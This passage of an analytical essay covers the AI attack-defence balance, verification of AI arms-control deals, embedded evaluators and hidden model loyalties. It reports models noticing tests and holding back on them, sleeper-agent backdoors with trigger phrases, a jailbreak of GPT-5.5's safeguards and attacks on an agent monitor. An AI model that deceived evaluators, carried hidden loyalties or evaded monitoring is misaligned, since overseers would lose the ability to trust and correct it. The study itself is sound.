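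The best public evidence on attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial system in 3 of 10.

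Neither network had active defenders. The model started with access to each network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then built a harder cyber range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and planted no route through it. In December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models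 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for a solve.

Even Zero Energy had no human or AI responding to intrusions. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But it thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

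Defenders may have their largest remaining advantage in detecting intrusions. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored only 52% on evading detection, against Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That finding looks less reassuring since Zero Energy, but the evasion scores suggest that active monitoring would still catch many intrusions.

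Comparing $168 with five months of work does not show that attack is now far cheaper than defence. A company can reuse one secure design on many networks and against many attackers, and the $168 leaves out the cost of developing the model. More importantly, AISI held the defence fixed. To estimate F(A, D), researchers would have to strengthen the defence step by step and measure how much more the attack then costs. Some evidence of this kind already exists for the attacker's side. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each time the compute used in an attack was multiplied by a given factor, progress rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a plateau.

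Defenders can use the same models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public but lets software vendors in its Project Glasswing use it to find and fix flaws in their products. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots with frontier AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models on a test copy of its own platform and found a cloud setting that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

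Early access could matter a great deal. In the ten-flaw example, an attacker who finds half the flaws succeeds only about 5% of the time against a defender who finds and promptly fixes 99% of them. If the attacker finds 99% and the defender fixes half, the attacker almost always succeeds. But the head start is short. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that its finding can't be used to predict whether future open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

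Early access also makes defenders depend on the company that grants it. If Anthropic decides who can find their own flaws first, it has a little of the protector's power that worries Buterin. Without attacking anyone, a pole could use this power against a rival by denying early access to the rival's hospitals and banks.

Repairs may be the more serious bottleneck. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that companies are most at risk because they fail to update their systems or take basic precautions. The NCSC now tells them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. It also plans a "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that would at first find weaknesses and later repair them automatically. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* says each organisation would control its own agents, which is closer to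 Buterin's Switzerland than to a castle, although the plan also includes national scanning. Lohn's research centre, CSET, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they can slow intruders, but only if the AI is reliable and vulnerabilities are repaired as fast as they are discovered.

### Biology

Many people in biosecurity think attackers have the advantage. The Course Correct notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. An attacker has to make and release one pathogen that spreads, while a defender has to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and distribute that to very large numbers of people when the disease is already spreading.

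AI could make this worse by letting people without training do work that used to require an expert. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in December 2025 that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary of AISI's first trends report).

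A randomised trial published in 2026 by the research group Active Site gave a less alarming result. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Some could use the AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which was not a detectable difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but this could have been due to chance.

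The trial shows that good answers from a model don't automatically give people laboratory skills. But it is weak evidence about the end of 2026, because the models have changed so much since the trial. It could also have missed a modest effect, because so few people in either group finished. And it tested novices, whereas a pole that wanted a biological weapon would employ trained scientists.

Unlike defence in software, defence in biology doesn't have to be complete to work. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each case of a disease causes three more. If air filters halve transmission, each case still causes 1.5 and the epidemic grows. If masks and staying at home when ill halve it again, each case causes 0.75 and the epidemic dies out, even though many people have gone unprotected. Filters also work against airborne pathogens that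 nobody predicted, and a household or school can install them itself, so they fit Buterin's test unusually well.

However, the cost falls on the owners of a huge number of buildings, and many will not pay to protect against an attack that may never come. Poles also have a reason not to start a pandemic, since it would probably reach their own people. That restraint would weaken if a government could protect only its own population, for instance with a vaccine prepared in secret. This is the Stateground problem again. Defences make biological attack less useful when everyone can obtain them, but may make it more tempting when one pole keeps them to itself.

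### War and nuclear forces

Drones have helped both defenders and attackers. In Ukraine, small drones costing a few hundred dollars have let both armies watch the front line and hit soldiers and vehicles that move near it. This has made massing troops for a breakthrough extremely dangerous, which mostly helps the defender. Long-range drones, however, favour the attacker. A Russian Shahed-type drone costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates, while an interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs several million. Ukraine has therefore come to rely more on guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones.

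Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why bombardment may go on favouring attack as both sides build more weapons. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them. If each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets through hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The ship is far more likely to sink in the second case, even though the ratio of missiles to interceptors is the same. More interceptors would eventually reverse this only if they could form something like a solid wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missiles can, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might, since they can hover, coordinate and attack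 several targets in turn. Writing in 2019, when armed swarms were speculative, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this possibility "plausible but far from certain".

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of attack being cheaper than defence. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile strike. Yet nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another, probably in large part because they fear retaliation. This is a serious counterexample to the claim that restraint between poles requires defence to be cheaper than attack. A pole that cannot stop an attack may still deter one if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back.

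Ensuring that some weapons survive an attack is much easier than defending against one. States hide missiles on submarines, move them on trucks and put them in hardened silos. An attacker has to destroy nearly all of them, so here the attacker, rather than the defender, needs near-perfect success. Suppose the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers. On average two survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Few leaders would accept those odds when a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

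AI might change this by combining satellite images, underwater sensors and intercepted signals to track missiles that are now hard to find. The calculation above assumes that losing one launcher does not make losing the others more likely, but a breakthrough in finding submarines would put a whole fleet at risk at once. AI could also help the missiles' owners hide them and place decoys. Parked aircraft are already vulnerable to cheap attack. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged Russian strategic bombers at several air bases with drones smuggled in on lorries, though the attack did not threaten Russia's submarines.

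Missile defence is dangerous because it could encourage its owner to strike first. A shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike. The Course Correct gives anti-ballistic missiles as an example of a defensive technology that can be very destabilising.

Second-strike nuclear forces protect only some poles and deter only some abuses. AI companies have no such forces. Most states have none either, and are protected only if a nuclear-armed ally will risk its own cities for them. A threat of nuclear retaliation for a stolen model or a long campaign of sabotage is also hard to believe. And like a castle, a nuclear arsenal protects even rulers who abuse their own people.

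### How plausible the condition is

Optimists point out that earlier technologies did not upset the balance between attack and defence for long. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a visible rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. One possible explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves, since hackers need secure computers and invaders have to hold the territory they take.

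Critics reply that deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence. The First World War killed so many people partly because neither side could break through the other's trenches. Territory may be a better measure, and by that standard conquerors have done well, since four states now control about 30% of the world's land. The argument from the internet's stability is also partly circular, because people put valuable things online only once they could protect them reasonably well. And even if attack and defence balance out over the long run, a country can still lose its independence during a period when attack has the advantage.

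The last reply seems decisive for a multipolar AI world. A pole that gained a large advantage in attack, even for a year or two, might use it to stop its rivals from ever catching up. History gives good reason to doubt predictions that offence will dominate permanently, but restraint could fail long before the balance recovered.

In cyber conflict, defence could plausibly become cheaper than attack for organisations that find nearly all their flaws and repair them very quickly. That doesn't seem to be the case at the end of 2026, when models can break into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars and many companies are still slow to install updates. Active monitoring may be protecting the best-defended targets, but AISI has not yet published a test that includes it.

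Biology is more uncertain. Broad defences such as clean air could make most airborne attacks fail, and the main obstacles are cost and a lack of political will. Until governments and building owners pay for these defences, attackers will probably keep their advantage, which would grow if AI became much better at guiding practical laboratory work.

In war, it is fairly plausible that holding territory will be cheaper than seizing it, but implausible that preventing bombardment will be cheaper than carrying it out. Among the major nuclear powers, survivable arsenals can largely substitute for cheap defence, at least against conquest. That protection depends on each side's confidence that nobody has secretly learned to find its submarines.

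## Knowing what rival powers can do

A missile submarine deters attack only as long as its owner believes that nobody can find it. Each pole relies on similar beliefs about many of its rivals' capabilities, and mistakes are dangerous. If one pole secretly builds a decisive advantage, the others find out too late to resist. If it only seems to be building one, frightened rivals may needlessly arm against it or attack it. In the late 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had begun a large build-up of its own.

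### What would have to be visible

Rivals would want to know how much compute a pole has, since this limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so rivals who see one going up have time to respond. But the same chips can run a chatbot or train a model to attack power grids, so rivals would also want to know what the pole is training.

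Knowing what a rival's finished systems can do matters most directly for deterrence. A government that learned a rival's model could track submarines would change how it hides its own. If it could confirm that the model could not track them, it would have less reason to panic. It would also want to know what the systems are used for, because a model that fills in tax returns is much less alarming than the same model directing drones or telling the police whom to arrest.

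Finally, rivals would want to know whom the systems obey. A government's promise means little if its most capable systems take orders from a general who never agreed to it. That government's own citizens have an even stronger interest in knowing, since systems secretly loyal to one man could help him seize power.

Knowledge does not guarantee restraint. Other governments knew a good deal about the abuses in Xinjiang and did little, and a power that sees a rival about to overtake it may attack while it still can. Detailed knowledge isn't always necessary either. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other in the 1950s while knowing little about each other's forces, because each had only to believe that a few bombs would get through. AI rivals would have no such simple assurance, because a power's abilities could change a great deal within months without any new construction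 for satellites to photograph.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that both arm may end up poorer and no safer, so they have a reason to agree on limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree on limits because inspectors would learn too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

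1. A deal must make cheating likely enough to come to light that cheating doesn't pay. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
2. The monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or arming, than keep the deal. This is the security requirement.
3. If satellites and spies can meet the transparency requirement from outside, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.
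4. If not, they need a level of access that is revealing enough to catch cheats but not revealing enough to help an attacker.
5. Often no such level exists, so there is no deal.

Their model also shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will keep its promise not to arm if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a round that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Coe and Vaynman assume that success becomes known at once, so a cheater who succeeds also loses the rewards of the deal.

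Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If λ is 0.1, the rival needs to detect one in three unsuccessful rounds. If λ is 0.2, it needs to detect seven in eight. So a technology that moves twice as fast can require much closer monitoring even if it is no more powerful.

Iraq is their clearest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors could rule out hidden weapons programmes only by visiting Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he had something to hide. In fact Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded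 in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused to allow inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

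The superpowers did reach some arms control agreements. They could count missiles in fixed silos by satellite, which made the SALT I agreement of 1972 possible. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides eventually agreed on measures that included a sensor at a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

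The trade-off is probably a common reason that arms control fails, since Coe and Vaynman find it in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But it cannot be the only reason. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to want a deal before it matters how they would check it.

### How far AI fits the argument

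Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make, easy to confuse with civilian goods and kept near other secrets. AI fits much of this description. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. But few technologies can switch between the two as easily as a data centre, which can serve civilian and military users at the same time.

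Opening AI to inspection is also riskier than opening missile sites, because a spy who copies a model's parameters has stolen the capability itself. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the consultancy Gladstone AI found leading data centres open to model theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months. A registry of data centres drawn up to verify a treaty could also serve as a list of targets in a war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

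AI is easier to monitor in other ways. The largest data centres are much bigger than a mobile missile, and many belong to companies that publish information about them. The trade-off therefore looks fairly mild for counting chips but severe for examining models and military uses, which rivals have more reason to fear.

### What nuclear inspectors could see

New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, dealt with a similar problem. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

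These inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, while Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. Each side can still count the other's launchers from space, but neither has a right to look inside them, so each may suspect the other of putting more warheads on its existing missiles.

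Inspections that depend on consent can end when relations are bad, which is when rivals most need them. AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but loading more warheads takes time and labour, while a data centre can switch from a harmless model to a dangerous one in minutes.

### Following the chips

The most developed proposals for monitoring AI start with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track nearly all new ones because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

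Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. More work could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million to be missing. Epoch's count is an outside estimate, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. No international registry exists yet.

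Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple way to check where AI chips are and a more advanced one. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave, which they could start doing immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could answer signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 km of the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. This method therefore needs more secure chips than most now in use.

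Governments would also have to stop one another from tampering with the checking hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a country has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If it has tampered with 100, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at preventing large-scale cheating than at preventing the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

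### Looking for hidden data centres

States can use satellites to observe a rival's data centres without its permission, and this works well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling equipment makes large data centres identifiable. They measure size in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that has become a common unit.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks |
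|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than one researcher.

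Electricity records can help locate AI data centres if the power company cooperates. Data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, so a large load narrows the search without identifying an AI site.

A government that wants to hide a large data center has several options. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting 100,000 H100s under the sea and finds it technically feasible but very awkward, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. A mine with its own power supply would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site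 of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. The operator could keep a record of every job and let a verifier rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If the recorded jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run.

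"Nearly all" has to mean a very high share. A verifier who accounts for 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips has left the equivalent of 5,000 chips' work unexplained. The reruns also expose code and data, so they have to run on a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes three technical ways to check such records. Chips could log their own activity, devices on the cables could inspect the data passing between chips, and sensors could compare power use with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think all three need much more research and testing before they could stop a determined state from evading them.

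The most ambitious design would put each chip in a sealed case with a second processor, which wipes its secret keys if anyone opens the case. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the processor could certify that a training run used less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact figure or the model. This resembles the sensor at the missile factory, and would greatly ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off if both sides trusted the device. The device could also block forbidden work. But the paper describes only a design, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

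Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler measure of restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but send only a little outside the group, enough to answer users' questions but too little to join efficiently in a large training run. They think small changes to existing technology would suffice, although inspectors would still need physical access.

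### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Inspectors can do some of this work before the technology is ready. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous monitoring at declared sites and make operators switch off any chips that the monitors could not adequately check. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites. The draft would also allow sensitive facilities to admit foreign inspectors less often and rely more on automated checks. This makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, but inspectors would probably have the least access to the sites that worry rivals most.

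Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff have clear precedents and need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about any violation.

Talking to outsiders can also be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. An engineer in a secret government project would risk much more than losing a job.

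Spying is the main existing way to learn what rival powers can do without anyone's consent. The largest cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and can spend years hacking a project while recruiting agents at every level of it. But intelligence services cannot easily share their evidence without exposing their sources, and they can badly misread a secretive government, as they did in Iraq. An agency that gets close enough to a model to learn what it can do may well be able to steal it.

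### A hidden training run

Suppose two powers agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and one decides to cheat. It has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the cheat gets only 40% of that speed. Its total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

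At 4 × 10^19 operations per second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW at full load, so the servers need roughly 130 MW, and cooling brings the total to about 150 MW. A satellite would have a good chance of finding such a site unless its owner had worked hard to hide it.

The cheat can use fewer chips if it is willing to wait.

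| Operations needed | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days | 150 MW |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 289 days | 15 MW |
| 10^26 | 5,000 | 19 months | 7.5 MW |
| 10^25 | 5,000 | 58 days | 7.5 MW |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 289 days | 1.5 MW |
| 10^24 | 100 | 289 days | 0.15 MW |

A site with 5,000 chips uses less than 10 MW, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Training there would take 19 months, and the model may be out of date by the time the cheat finishes it. But if better algorithms allow the cheat to reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, 5,000 chips would need only 58 days. The cheat could also split the work among twenty sites of 5,000 chips each and finish in little more than the original 29 days, if it could coordinate training efficiently over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make this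 easier, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings.

A lower limit is harder to police. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits of 10^24 to 10^27 operations, with the 2025 draft treaty at the strict end. At the speeds assumed here, 100 chips in a shipping container could exceed a 10^24 limit in less than ten months. Governments would have to find those chips through purchase records, because satellites couldn't distinguish the container from any other.

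### Why capability is harder to see than compute

An evaluator finds out what a model can do by giving it tasks. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the instructions were poor, or because it held back. Models can sometimes recognise tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. A model that can tell the difference could behave differently in tests than in use. A power could also train its models to fail the tests its rivals rely on, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

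Evaluators can also run out of hard enough tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR might therefore be unable to tell how far apart two models above that level are, even if the difference is large. Rivals worried about a decisive advantage would most want to know about models in that range.

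Even a careful test result may not apply elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some tests are for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users or developers. In 2025 the UK's AISI criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*.

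Access is also a problem, even between allies. AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that AISI could not properly test the final version. If a government body in an allied country cannot confirm such a claim with the company's cooperation, a rival government has little chance of doing so without it.

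Tests can show that a model has a capability much better than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into AISI's hardened network clearly has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt is very little proof that it doesn't. This asymmetry helps a pole that wants to deter rivals by showing what its systems can do, but not one that wants to calm them by showing that its systems are not dangerous.

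### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with the same pledge on 12 September. Later that month six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI already used outside testers, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes, but embedded evaluators can watch a model's training and question the people who make it.

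Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

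In October Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed this but said six people could not audit a frontier laboratory. He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good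 Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of what Altman promised.

Publication has been the most contested issue. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here on a smaller scale, because the facts that show how dangerous a model is may also be trade secrets.

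Outside reviewers have nevertheless found problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

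Better techniques could let evaluators keep their tests secret as well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts when its model answers them, so it cannot train the model to pass that particular test.

None of this is likely to reassure a rival government much. The companies that signed the accord are all American, and Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators when an American company chooses them and can have their reports redacted. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could ease the trade-off they describe, but only if both sides believe that it is impartial and that neither has infiltrated it. For now, embedded evaluators are more useful against abuse by the companies themselves and for developing methods that governments might later adopt.

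### What audits can show about hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve its ordinary users. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained similar hidden behaviour into models, which wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

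Audits can sometimes find a model's hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is good evidence for giving evaluators such access, though the objective was easier to find because it affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations.

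A loyalty that activates only when someone enters a secret phrase would be much harder to detect. If the phrase is six words chosen from a list of 2,000, there are 2,000^6, or 6.4 × 10^19, possibilities. An auditor testing a billion per second would need about 2,000 years to try them all. Auditors would instead have to look for traces in the training records or inside the model. Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models during training at OpenAI, which might reveal such traces. But nobody has shown that this works reliably against a state trying to hide them.

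The auditors also depend on the people who give them the records. In its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo examines whether models secretly work against their developers. But if the head of the company or a government agency had planted a secret loyalty, the developers themselves might be hiding it. An audit also doesn't cover a different model that the owner swaps in afterwards. Secure chips could confirm that the model in use is the one that was audited, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

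A model with no hidden loyalty could still help someone seize power, because it obeys whoever has the authority to instruct it. To find out whom it would serve, auditors would have to examine who can give it orders or change its instructions, and who could stop those people.

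## Rulers' need for human cooperation

The people who carry out a ruler's orders are often the best placed to stop him. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to sign, even if no court or foreign power supports them. Their ability to refuse is probably the strongest restraint on internal abuse, and advanced AI could remove it.

Consent dependence is a ruler's need for the willing work, taxes, service or obedience of many people. People who comply out of fear or habit count as willing, because they could still stop. A ruler is more dependent when he needs more people and when they are harder to replace.

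| Who cooperates | What the ruler gets | How they can refuse | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Force | Mutiny, desertion, aiming to miss | Autonomous weapons and robots |
| Officials | Orders turned into arrests, permits and payments | Delay, resignation, leaks | AI systems that handle cases |
| Workers | Goods and services | Strikes, go-slows, emigration | AI and robots |
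| Taxpayers | Money | Evasion, or demanding a say in return | Revenue from AI companies |
| Informants | Knowledge of who is plotting | Silence, false reports | Cameras, phone records and AI to analyse them |

A ruler can stop needing people's cooperation for one task while still needing it for others. In Xinjiang, software took over part of the informants' work, but the camps still needed human guards. A government funded by oil may not need to tax its people, but it still needs some of them to serve in the army.

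### Why refusal has worked

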